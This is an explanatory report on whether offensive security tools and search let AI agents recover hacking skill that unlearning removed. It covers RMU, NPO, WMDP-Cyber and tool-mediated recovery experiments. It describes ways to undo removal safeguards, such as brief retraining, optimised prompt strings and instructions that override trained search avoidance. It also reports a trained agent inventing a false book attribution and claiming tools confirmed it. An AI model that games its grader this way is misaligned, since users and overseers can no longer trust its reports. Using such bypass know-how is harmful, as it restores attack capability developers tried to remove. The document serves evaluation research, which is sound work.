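# Can offensive security tools replace exploitation skill removed from AI agents?

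## Background: offensive skill in a model and offensive tools outside it

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems to find their weaknesses, usually with the owner's permission. Large language models can do a growing share of this work, and the same skill can help people who attack without permission. Some developers therefore try to remove the skill, either by keeping texts about attacks out of the training data or by altering the trained model. Neither method affects the software that security professionals have written over decades to do the same work, and a model can run that software.

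Suppose a developer has removed a model's ability to write exploits, code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of the machine running it. A user asks the model to attack a server running outdated software with a well-known flaw. The exploit the model writes does not work, but the user has also connected the model to Metasploit, a large open-source library of ready-made exploits that includes one for this flaw. The model now has to find that exploit, recognise that it fits, and launch it. How much the removal hinders the attack depends on how much of the difficulty came from writing the exploit rather than from these remaining steps.

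Such connections exist. In May 2026 Rapid7, the security company that maintains Metasploit, released an official interface through which AI applications can search the library and read the data it has gathered about target machines. The first version could only read, and Rapid7 planned to add tools for running the library's contents later. Software that can type commands on a computer does not need the official interface, though. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators*, a survey of penetration-testing systems built on language models, already list Metasploit among the tools for such systems. (A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses.)

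### Vulnerabilities, exploits and CVE numbers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The definition in NVD's *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers weaknesses in software and hardware code that damage confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. Rapid7's *Glossary* has a wider definition that includes weak passwords. The wider definition is more useful for thinking about removing exploitation skill from a model, because a model that cannot write exploits can still guess an administrator's password.

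An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain an effect, such as running commands on the target. Rapid7 distinguishes the exploit from its payload, the code that runs on the target after the exploit succeeds. A payload might, for example, give the attacker a command prompt. Because the two are separate, a person can combine one specialist's exploit with another's payload without writing either.

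Once a flaw is public, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, each number refers to one specific vulnerability, so that people and automated systems can be sure they are exchanging information about the same one. Authorised organisations assign the numbers and publish a record describing each flaw. The record is not an exploit, and someone may publish working exploit code soon afterwards, much later, or never.

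A vulnerability is known if it is already public and new if it is not, so no ready-made exploit exists for a new one. Security professionals often call new vulnerabilities zero-days, but Tarre (2026), in *Google warns of surge in enterprise zero-day attacks*, reserves the word for flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has released a patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 of these in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. The counts include only the cases Google tracked and may change as older incidents come to light.

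Tarre reported that by March 2026, patches existed for every flaw in Google's 2025 count. Each had therefore become a known vulnerability, dangerous mainly to owners who had not installed the patch. Tool libraries add exploits for known vulnerabilities. Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* records 139 new modules (packaged components, which include exploits) from 66 contributors, 41 of them new that year. Even a language model with its offensive skill intact has no training data on flaws that surfaced after its training ended, so it too depends on outside sources for those.

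### Four kinds of tool

A scanner is a program that probes systems and reports which services and known vulnerabilities they appear to have. Administrators need scanners because a large organisation rarely has an accurate list of its machines, let alone of the software version on each. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes scanning as a fairly quick and easy way to measure exposure. Scanners find outdated versions, missing patches and bad settings, and often suggest fixes.

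A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and records which ones make it crash. A crash may mean that the program mishandles its memory, and attackers can exploit some of these errors. Software makers run fuzzers on their own products to find such errors first. Because a fuzzer doesn't rely on a list of known flaws, it can lead to new vulnerabilities, unlike a scanner that matches against such a list. However, its output is only a set of crashing inputs. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes fuzzers as open-ended in what they may discover but limited in impact, because the findings themselves are inert.

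An exploit framework is a library of packaged exploits with a common interface, and Metasploit is the best-known example. Rapid7's *Metasploit Framework* lists several types of module, including exploits for particular vulnerabilities, payloads, auxiliary modules such as scanners and fuzzers, and modules that gather information from a machine after a break-in. Defenders want packaged exploits because a scanner reports only that a vulnerability may be present. A tester can prove it by running the exploit, which helps persuade a manager to take the system offline for repair.

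The last kind, the exploit database, is a public collection of exploit code and write-ups. OffSec's *About The Exploit Database* describes the most prominent one, Exploit-DB, as a non-profit archive for penetration testers and vulnerability researchers. OffSec, a security training company, maintains it and gathers material from direct submissions, mailing lists and other public sources. The archive collects exploits and proofs of concept (code that shows a flaw to be real) rather than advisories. Unlike the code in a framework, code from so many contributors has no common interface, and a user may have to read, repair and adapt it before it works on a particular target. A framework's maintainers have already done much of that work.

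Peng and colleagues note in their survey that many of the core tools began in network defence or system maintenance, and that penetration testing is their offensive application. Regulation also creates demand for testing, and the survey names the payment card industry's data security standard and the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act as examples. A developer worried about a model with access to a scanner therefore cannot assume that the scanner will be hard to get, or that its presence on a computer is suspicious.

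### The stages of an attack

Practitioners divide attacks into stages in several ways. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. NIST divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and testers can return from attack to discovery. Five stages are enough for asking what a tool can take over: finding targets, identifying a weakness, exploiting it, moving on to other machines, and reaching the goal.

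Finding targets means learning which machines exist and what they run. Programs accept network connections at numbered ports. A port scanner tries the ports, lists those that respond and often identifies the software and version behind them. The person running the scanner needs general knowledge of networking and of the ports and protocols that different operating systems use. NIST observes that port scanning is highly automated "but interpretation of the scanned data is not". A firewall can hide machines, and an administrator can make a server report a false version.

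To identify a weakness, an attacker compares what is running with what is known to be flawed. Vulnerability scanners do this automatically from a stored list of signatures, so they replace much of the attacker's memory but less of the attacker's judgement. NIST warns that scanners report many vulnerabilities that don't exist and miss others that do, and recommends that someone with expertise in networks and operating systems interpret the results. Scanners also assess flaws one at a time, so they may rate several minor flaws as low risk and miss that the combination is serious. Human testers can find new or obscure vulnerabilities that a scanner misses, but they are much slower.

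Tools change the demands on a person most at the exploitation stage. Without a ready-made exploit, a person must understand why the flaw exists, work out how to exploit it, write code that does so and debug that code against a target that may crash at every failed attempt. A packaged exploit for a known vulnerability already includes much of that work, but the person still has to pick the right one, fit it to the target and notice whether it worked. NIST's minimum skills for penetration testing are still much higher than those for scanning: extensive knowledge of networks and operating systems, advanced knowledge of vulnerabilities and exploits, and familiarity with ways of evading detection.

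An attacker's first success seldom gives full control. It often gives only limited rights on one machine, which may not be the one that matters. The attacker then has to raise those rights, collect passwords and other information, and use the machine to reach others that were invisible from outside. A multi-host attack moves through several machines in this way to reach its goal. Tools help with each separate action. Password crackers, for example, test huge numbers of guesses against a system's stored, scrambled passwords. But the operator still has to keep track of the attack as a whole, which means remembering that a password from one machine may open another, deciding which route to try next, and giving up on routes that lead nowhere. The attacker must also look for targets and weaknesses again from each newly reached machine, so small errors of judgement have many chances to accumulate.

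The attacker's goal depends on the victim. It may be to copy a customer database, halt a service or keep hidden access for later. Software can copy the files, but someone has to know which files are worth copying and where that type of organisation would keep them. Authorised testers often stop before completing this stage, and NIST notes that a test can end at the point where another step would cause damage. The tools that testers share may therefore contain less of the skill this stage requires.

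### Agents, tool calls and scaffolds

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it calls tools, reads the results and decides the next step. A tool call is model output in an agreed format that names a tool and its settings. Software around the model, called the scaffold, reads the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The scaffold supplies prompts, memory, a planning structure and access to tools. Toolchain is a broader term for everything outside the model's weights that the agent can use, including documents and stored exploits.

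Papers use the terms slightly differently. Peng and colleagues define an agent as a model with an assigned role, its own working context and the authority to make decisions, so one system may contain several agents, such as one that plans and one that runs commands. Happe and colleagues divide a typical penetration-testing agent into a model and a scaffold, and note that an operator can often replace the model after the tool's release. Someone who releases a scaffold with an unlearned model therefore has little control over which model later runs in it.

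Giving an agent tools doesn't give it the skill to use them. Peng and colleagues break tool use into deciding whether a tool is needed, which one to use, and how to call it correctly. They add that most security tools were made for human experts, produce complicated output, and rely on the expert's knowledge for timing. With Metasploit and a port scanner, the model doesn't have to write its own code, but it still has to make these three decisions. Most agents also have general tools, such as the ability to run any Python program or system command, which a capable model can use to build what its toolchain lacks. These general tools are less useful to a model without offensive skill, but it can still use them to run code that someone else wrote.

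### What removal tries to take away

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Weight-level unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge or skill and keeps the rest. Developers use a forget set of material the model should no longer know and a retain set of material it should still know, then compare the result with the intact model, which is the same model before any removal. A model trained to refuse still has the skill, and a user who gets around the refusal can use it, whereas unlearning is meant to remove the skill itself. Leaving the material out of training is meant to keep the model from learning the skill in the first place.

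Offensive skill covers several things, and removing each affects an agent differently. The simplest are facts, such as which versions of a program have a flaw, what a CVE number refers to, and which service normally uses which port. Public databases hold nearly all of these facts, so an agent with web access loses little when its weights no longer contain them.

Procedures are ways of doing things, such as turning a particular type of memory error into control over a program, or moving from one machine in a corporate network to the next. A model can know the facts and lack the procedure. When Peng and colleagues had agents attack known vulnerabilities, in about 57% of runs the agent named the right CVE but failed to build a working exploit, even though no skill had been removed from the models. A packaged exploit is a stored procedure, so a framework can supply a missing procedure when a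 database of facts cannot. Operating the framework is also a procedure. A developer can include it in the forget set, but the manual is still available on the web.

Exploitation skill and the use of offensive tools both depend on general abilities, namely coding, debugging and planning. Finding out why a program crashed takes much the same reasoning whether the person wants to repair it or break into it. Most customers pay for these abilities, so developers cannot sensibly remove them and should include them in the retain set. But an agent also needs them to read a scanner's report, adapt someone else's code or recover from a failed step. If exploit writing is largely general ability applied to a few facts, removal will either fail or damage ordinary programming. If it is largely a separate stock of techniques, removal can work, but toolmakers can package the techniques that people can write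 down. New vulnerabilities complicate the second case, because nobody has yet packaged an exploit for them.

How far tools undo a removal is a matter for measurement. Tool-mediated recovery is the return, through tools, of information or ability that an unlearned model had lost. The recovered share puts a number on it:

recovered share = (unlearned model with tools − unlearned model without tools) ÷ (intact model with tools − unlearned model without tools)

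In a hypothetical example, an unlearned model completes 10 of 100 test attacks without tools and 40 with them, while the intact model completes 60 with the same tools. The recovered share is the 30 attacks the unlearned model gains from tools divided by the 50-attack gap between its score without tools and the intact model's score with them, or 60%. A share of 100% would mean that, for anyone with the tools, removing the skill made no difference to the number of attacks completed. The share does not distinguish skill the model regained from skill it no longer needed because a packaged exploit was available. An unlearned model may score well with Metasploit and still be unable to explain or write any of the exploits it ran.

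## How offensive knowledge is removed from a model, and what the tests measure

The recovered share compares an unlearned model with the same model before removal, so its value depends on how developers remove the skill and how they check that it has gone. Most removal methods follow one plan, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, write as a sum that training makes as small as possible:

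loss = suppression loss on the forget set + λ × preservation loss on the retain set

A loss is a number that measures how far the model is from the behaviour its developers want, and training changes the weights in small steps to lower it. The factor λ sets how much the term that penalises damage to the model's other abilities counts relative to the term that rewards forgetting. If λ is zero, that damage doesn't raise the loss, and the easiest way to stop the model from explaining attacks is to ruin it altogether. If λ is very large, the weights hardly move and the model forgets little.

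The cybersecurity experiments repeatedly use two methods. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) interferes with the model's internal calculations. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the model less likely to write certain texts.

### Representation misdirection

Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024. A language model splits text into tokens, pieces roughly as long as a short word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers use to predict the next token. RMU scrambles these activations when the text concerns the unwanted subject.

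The developer first makes a frozen copy of the model and chooses one layer to work on. Next comes a target: a list of random numbers as long as an activation, scaled to a length of one and then multiplied by a constant. The target stays the same throughout training. The developer then feeds the model text from the forget set and measures how far each token's activation lies from the target. Text from the retain set goes through both the model and the frozen copy, and the developer measures how far apart their activations are. Training adjusts the weights at and just before the chosen layer to shrink both distances, and repeats this on new batches of text. The loss is:

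loss = average of ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained, and h₀ is the activation in the frozen copy. The vector u is the random direction, c is the constant that sets the target's length, and α sets the trade-off between the two terms, as λ does. Double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, so each squared term is a squared distance. The first term reaches zero when every token of forget text produces the same meaningless activation, whether the passage is about memory errors or stolen passwords. The second reaches zero when the model produces the same activations on ordinary text as the frozen copy.

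The later layers keep their old weights, but when the model reads text on the forgotten subject, they now receive an input with little information about what the text said, and their output becomes incoherent. Easley and Farquhar (2025) found in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that RMU models often answered questions on the forgotten subject with nonsense, such as strings built mostly from the word "of". An RMU model can therefore be less coherent than a person who never studied hacking, who would get things wrong but still talk sensibly about it.

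That could matter for an agent, which has to read its tools' output. If a scanner's report is similar enough to the forget text, an RMU model might become incoherent when it reads the report, and a ready-made exploit would then be of little use, but if the report looks like ordinary system output, the model might read it normally and continue. Which of these would happen can't be determined from scores on question tests.

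### Negative preference optimisation

NPO grew out of a cruder method called gradient ascent, which trains the model to find the forget text less and less probable. Nothing in gradient ascent tells training when to stop, and it tends to wreck the whole model. NPO treats the forget text as a rejected answer and eases off once the model has largely stopped producing it. In effect, each training step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight:

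weight = 2p^β ÷ (p^β + p₀^β)

In this formula, p is the probability that the model now gives the text, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. At the start, p equals p₀ and the weight is 1. With β set to 1, the weight falls to about 0.18 when the text is a tenth as probable as it was originally, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Developers usually add a retain term because the falling weight slows the damage to other abilities but doesn't prevent it.

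### Scores on WMDP-Cyber

WMDP-Cyber is the usual test of whether removal worked. It is the cybersecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) reports that 1,987 of them cover cybersecurity, 1,273 biosecurity and 408 chemical security. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Researchers pair the benchmark with MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic subjects, to see what else the model lost.

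Some results come close to the ideal of a low WMDP-Cyber score and an unchanged MMLU score. Easley and Farquhar started from Gemma 2 9B, an open model that answered 58% of the WMDP-Cyber questions correctly. RMU cut that score by 24 points, to about 34%, and the MMLU score changed by a tenth of a point. On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU cut the WMDP-Cyber score by 18.7 points, again with no loss on MMLU.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. With this method, Zephyr-7B, another small open model, fell from 43.1% to 26.5% on WMDP-Cyber and from 58.9% to 58.1% on MMLU. Because the weights are unchanged, anyone who has a copy of the model can run it without the redirection.

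NPO tends to reduce a model's general knowledge more than RMU does. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on Zephyr-7B with the benchmark's biology questions. RMU lowered the biology score from 67.1% to 30.5% and the MMLU score by one point. NPO lowered the biology score further, to 22.8%, but lowered the MMLU score by more than ten points.

All of these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters. They also had limited offensive knowledge to begin with. Assuming a model either knows an answer or guesses among the four options, Zephyr knew about 24% of the answers before the redirection, when it scored 43.1%, and about 2% afterwards, when it scored 26.5%. This is weak evidence of what would happen to a model that can write working exploits, whose skill is greater and may be more closely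 tied to programming.

### Harmless questions and a realistic floor

Part of WMDP-Cyber has little to do with attacks. Easley and Farquhar checked 128 of its questions by hand and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about which program compresses files and one about which command changes a file's permissions. A model that lost all its dangerous knowledge and nothing else would still answer many of these correctly. Suppose that it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its usual 58% on the other 20:

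(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) ÷ 128 ≈ 0.30

Gemma's realistic floor is therefore about 30%, or about 37% if it knows every harmless answer. Its score after RMU was 34%, between the two, so the test cannot show whether any dangerous knowledge was left. The same calculation for Zephyr gives about 28%, slightly above its score of 26.5%. RMU may also have removed some of Zephyr's harmless knowledge, although a gap that small could be chance.

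The harmless questions cover command-line tasks that agents do all the time, such as changing permissions and unpacking files. A model that can no longer do them will struggle to run tools of any kind. A developer who lowers the score to 25% might therefore reduce the model's hacking ability partly by making it worse at ordinary work, which customers would notice.

### Breaking the skill into parts

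A single percentage also does not show which parts of the skill have gone. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (Lang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces UNCD-Cyber, a test designed to identify them. Its categories come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. A language model wrote about 34,000 questions, which seven doctoral students in computer science helped to validate. About 26,000 are easy questions that cover one technique each. The other 8,000 describe scenarios and combine two techniques on average. A further 2,000 questions test ordinary computer science knowledge, which the model should keep.

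Lang and colleagues then borrowed a method from education research. They treated each model, and each intermediate version saved during unlearning, as a student, and recorded which questions it got right. Because they knew which techniques each question tested, they could estimate the student's mastery of each part of the skill. They ran eight unlearning methods on two models. These are some of their results for Llama-3-8B, in percent except for fluency, which runs up to 10:

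| Version of Llama-3-8B | Attack questions | Computer science | General knowledge (MMLU) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 5.6 |
| RMU | 58.7 | 56.6 | 61.1 | 5.4 |
| NPO | 29.8 | 33.4 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| NPO with a retain term | 50.1 | 55.3 | 60.0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 16.8 | 30.2 | 59.8 | 4.0 |

NPO alone looks successful in the first column, but the resulting model scored below guessing on general knowledge and could no longer write fluently. Adding a retain term prevented most of this damage but also most of the forgetting. RMU had little effect, although Easley and Farquhar had used it to cut the score of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B by 18.7 points. The two teams used different forget texts, questions and training schedules, so RMU's success seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

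The last row gives the most reason to worry about using MMLU to detect side effects. Gradient ascent with a retain term removed knowledge of computers along with knowledge of attacks. The model's computer science score nearly halved, but its MMLU score fell by only about two points. Its 16.8% on the attack questions is below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it was no longer answering the questions properly.

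Scores fell more for some tactics than for others. The gradient ascent model still showed proficiency in collection, the tactic of gathering valuable data from a victim's machines. The model trained using NPO with a retain term kept most of its knowledge of reconnaissance, the study of a target before an attack. An agent with a scanner would lose little if its knowledge of reconnaissance were removed, but knowledge of collection is harder to replace with tools.

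Lang and colleagues also found that the ordinary percentage score tracked their estimate of average mastery closely, with a correlation of 0.93. The percentage is therefore a fair measure of how much knowledge a model has lost overall, but it gives little information about which knowledge was lost. They built a follow-up procedure, UNCD-Agent, which does no hacking itself but finds the knowledge that survived and generates more text to unlearn it. It reduced the models' knowledge of the tactics it targeted, but also slightly further reduced their general usefulness.

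### Suppressed or gone

A low score may also mean only that the model still has the knowledge but no longer expresses it. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, tested this on a simplified version of NPO and found that just 32 steps of further training closed more than half of the gap between the unlearned model and the original. Easley and Farquhar also acknowledge that their own method may leave the knowledge in the weights in a form that the model cannot put into words.

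Li and colleagues argue that suppressed ability returns so easily because unlearning lowers the model's current output on the forbidden subject without limiting how strongly the weights respond to further training on that subject. In their experiments with facts about fictional authors, models with very low scores after RMU or NPO improved substantially after the same short course of new training.

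Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, doubt that such recoveries always prove that the knowledge was still there. They discuss an earlier case in which an RMU model's score on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on just five samples from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4%. To show that training on unrelated material can raise a score, they trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors. It improved on questions about other invented authors it had never read about, evidently because it had picked up patterns in how the questions were written.

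Prompts can add knowledge as well. One attack places an optimised string of 100 tokens in front of every question. Feng and colleagues calculated that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits of information, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to encode the right answers to 55% of the biology questions. The attack scored nearly 55%. It restored most of the score when the researchers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but very little when the model had to write the answer out. Removal therefore held up better on the written test, which is closer to an agent's work because an agent writes out its commands.

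Only people who hold a model's weights, or can pay a provider to adjust them, can retrain it. Tools leave the weights unchanged, so a removal that resists every attempt at retraining could still fail against an agent that finds what it needs in a toolkit.

### From answering questions to attacking systems

Multiple-choice tests have a more basic weakness as evidence about attacks, because the model only has to recognise the right answer. An attacker has to notice that a problem exists, choose an approach, write or run something, read an unexpected error message and try again, often dozens of times. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can carry out an attack. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, agents often named the right vulnerability and still failed to exploit it. A low score can also mislead, because a model that has forgotten the facts but can still debug code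 might look them up.

Hands-on tests avoid the problem by checking what happens on a real system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes one of them, ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and must build an exploit. The test awards up to 16 flags for progress, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. A program checks each claim and repeats the run with a different memory layout, so that a lucky or copied value does not count.

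Scores like these measure exploitation much more directly than WMDP-Cyber does. Unlike a question test, they would also show the stage at which an unlearned model gets stuck. If a model can cause a crash but can't turn it into control of the machine, a packaged exploit might fill that gap, at least for known vulnerabilities.

### Leaving cyber training out

Some developers try to limit a model's cyber skill during training so they don't have to remove it later. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.7. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to reduce them more than its other abilities. The article doesn't give the method or the size of the effect, so it is unclear whether Anthropic used anything resembling unlearning.

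Anthropic took a simpler approach with Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. It describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model without specific training for cyber tasks, and attributes the model's cyber skill to gains in general ability. Anthropic gave much the same account of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Eduard Kovacs reports that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weaker exploit skill as a deliberate result of not training it specifically for cyber tasks.

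Skipping targeted practice on cyber tasks is a milder step than keeping texts about attacks out of the training data. Anthropic skipped this practice for Opus 5 but trained the model on data that includes public web pages. Its account of cleaning the data mentions removing duplicates and sorting text by type, but not removing security material, so the model has presumably read plenty of exploit code and write-ups.

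The effect of that omission is unclear. In Anthropic's own tests, run with safeguards off, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5, the company's more capable cyber model, at finding flaws but well behind it at exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute found the two similarly capable in simulated attacks on small, weakly defended networks. Exploit writing may need practice that the other skills don't, or it may be harder and improve later as models become more capable in general. The results fit both explanations equally well, and only a second Opus 5, trained identically except for added cyber tasks, could separate them.

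The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute leans towards the view that attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of progress in autonomy and programming. If that is right, leaving offensive knowledge out of a model delays these skills, and each stronger general model will regain some of what its predecessor lacked.

### The missing experiment

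A search of research preprints in December 2026 found no test in which a model worked as a hacking agent with tools after unlearning cyber knowledge, and so no measurement of the recovered share for offensive skill. Developers may have run such a test privately.

Published work covers unlearning and tool use separately. Unlearning researchers mostly test small models on questions, without tools. Agent researchers test strong, intact models. For example, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tests six of the strongest models available, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 hacking challenges at up to $3 per attempt. Such work provides only one of the three scores in the recovered share, the score of the intact model with tools. No one has published unlearned versions of the models it tests.

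Connecting tools to existing unlearned models might not be very informative. Suppose that an intact model of Zephyr's size completes 2 attacks out of 100 with tools, and its unlearned version completes 1 without them. The recovered share is then calculated from a difference of one attack, so one lucky run could move it from 0% to 100%. A useful measurement needs a model that can attack systems well before unlearning, but developers of such models rarely publish unlearned versions. For now, estimates of what tools restore have to rest on related evidence, the closest of which comes from experiments that give unlearned models search tools.

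## Recovering removed information through search, retrieval and documents

Suppose a developer has used unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of Stephen King, and a user asks it who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, a collection that influenced King. Without a search tool, the model names the wrong writer. With one, it can write a query, find H. P. Lovecraft's name in the results and copy it into its reply. The model has to recognize that a search would help, write a usable query and pick the answer out of the results, but it doesn't have to remember who wrote the book.

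The example comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, who call the effect tool-mediated recovery. *UnUnlearning* (2024) had already made the underlying argument that anyone can put removed knowledge back by including it in the prompt. This works even after a perfect removal, because a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned. Tools make this easier because the user doesn't need to have the information first.

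### Search after unlearning

Chen and colleagues consider a developer who makes a model unlearn a subject and then releases it. Someone else gives the model whatever tools and prompts they like and tries to get the removed information out. They succeed if the information appears in the final answer.

The experiments tested open Qwen models with four to eight billion parameters on RWKU and MUSE. RWKU covers real famous people, with fill-in-the-blank questions, direct questions and prompts designed to trick the model into answering. Its score measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the reply. MUSE covers the Harry Potter books. The agent could search the web, open pages and query local databases of biographies and book passages, so the removed facts were available to it.

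The intact four-billion-parameter model scored 57.7 on RWKU. NPO, which makes the forget text less probable, lowered the score to 44.6. With tools, the unlearned model scored 68.6 and the intact model 74.6, so the recovered share was:

(68.6 − 44.6) ÷ (74.6 − 44.6) = 24 ÷ 30 = 80%

NPO lowered the model's score by 13 points without tools and by 6 points with them. The unlearned model with tools also did better than the intact model without them, because the search results contained facts that even the intact model didn't know. The scaffold itself made little difference. With its tools switched off, the unlearned model scored 45.8, about one point more than it did as a plain chatbot.

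The other models and the second test give these recovered shares, all for NPO:

| Test and model | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools | Intact, with tools | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 44.6 | 68.6 | 74.6 | 80% |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.1 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 82% |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 28.3 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 99% |
| MUSE, Qwen-3-4B | 9.7 | 29.8 | 43.3 | 60% |
| MUSE, Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.0 | 32.9 | 34.9 | 92% |

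Unlearning had the largest effect on the eight-billion-parameter model, cutting its score without tools from 58.2 to 28.3, yet tools restored almost all of the loss. More thorough forgetting didn't make recovery harder. The lowest share recovered, 60%, may partly reflect general damage to the model. That unlearned agent scored 56.7 on book questions it was supposed to keep answering, compared with 67.8 for the intact agent. The model that recovered 92% scored almost the same on these questions with and without unlearning.

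The recovered share also depended on the unlearning method. On RWKU with the smallest model, it was 53% after gradient ascent and 78% after training the model to say it doesn't know.

Some of the recovery may come from knowledge the model still had rather than from text it read. In one case, the unlearned model with tools was asked where King was born. It replied that the search had found nothing specific about the author's birthplace, then correctly answered Portland, Maine, "based on general knowledge". The fact was evidently still in the weights, and the search may have helped to bring it out. NPO often suppresses knowledge without erasing it, so the 24 points probably include both facts that the model read and facts that it had never lost.

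### Training the agent not to look

Chen and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a method they call agentic tool unlearning. It starts with ordinary unlearning, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task several times and training makes the better attempts more likely.

The model works in a simulated agent environment with search tools and makes four attempts at each question. A second language model grades each attempt, including the searches. On questions about a removed subject, the model earns one point for a refusal or an uninformative answer. It loses half a point for a search aimed at the subject, even if the search finds nothing. It loses one point if the information turns up anywhere in the attempt and two if the final answer reveals it. On other questions, the grader rewards correct answers and penalises needless refusals. Training also includes 80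 exercises with unrelated tools, such as a calendar and an order-lookup service, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid tools altogether. A further penalty keeps the model close to its state after the first stage.

The second stage lowered the unlearned agent's RWKU score from 68.6 to 47.5. Measured from the same starting point of 44.6, the recovered share fell from 80% to about 10%. The agent still used a tool on 64% of the questions about removed people, down from 77%, so much of the drop came from changes in what it searched for and how it used the results. When asked again about *The Lurking Fear*, it searched a film database, then credited the book to another horror writer, Ramsey Campbell, and said that external knowledge confirmed this. The grading scheme does not penalize false answers about removed subjects, so a model can score well by making things up.

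The training also affected knowledge that the model should have kept. On questions about subjects close to the removed ones, the agent's score fell from 60.6 to 55.8. The seven-billion-parameter model lost six points on such questions, but the eight-billion-parameter model gained five. On 40 tasks with kinds of tools not included in the training, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. The result also depended heavily on the grader. With a different grading model, the RWKU score after the second stage was 60.0 instead of 47.5.

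Chen and colleagues tested some ways around the training. Swapping the search tools for others of the same type made almost no difference. Adding an instruction to retrieve information before answering raised the score from 47.5 to 59.6, and an instruction to copy the tool's output exactly raised it to 57.7. They leave agents that keep a memory between tasks, and stronger attacks such as rewording queries or chaining several tools, to future work. Their threat model covers people who control the prompts and tools, but not people who retrain the model. The test on new questions had only 19 questions, all about Stephen King.

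A version for offensive security would face a further difficulty, because harmful searches are harder to identify than searches about Stephen King. Someone patching a server and someone attacking it may look up the same CVE record, so a grader that penalised the search would penalise the defender as well. The attacker could also search separately and paste the result into the prompt, which leaves only the penalty on the final answer to stop the model.

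### A benchmark in which tools lowered the scores

Tools do not raise the score in every experiment. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, introduce AUBench, a test built around 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only know about them from the researchers' own training. Lin and colleagues taught the facts to two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and then used three methods, including NPO, to unlearn ten of the authors. They tested each model alone, with a memory store, with a search tool over local pages, and with both. Averaged over the six unlearned models, the scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, were:

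| Condition | Ten deleted authors | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 29.7 | 34.9 |
| With memory | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| With search | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| With both | 20.6 | 39.8 |

Search more than halved the score on the deleted authors. This looks like the opposite of the RWKU result, but whether it is depends on what the search tool could find, which the paper describes inconsistently. According to a figure caption, the memory store and the searchable pages contained no record of the deleted authors. But Lin and colleagues also describe building the benchmark from all 200 authors, producing 200 author records and 4,000 facts for the search tool.

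The scores support the caption, at least for the memory store. Memory raised the score by 22 points for the other authors but by only 4 for the deleted ones, which would be strange if the store covered both groups equally. One published example suggests the opposite. When asked about a deleted author, an unlearned model with memory correctly mentioned that the author's mother was a zoologist, a detail the model had left out without memory. The model may have read this in the store or remembered it.

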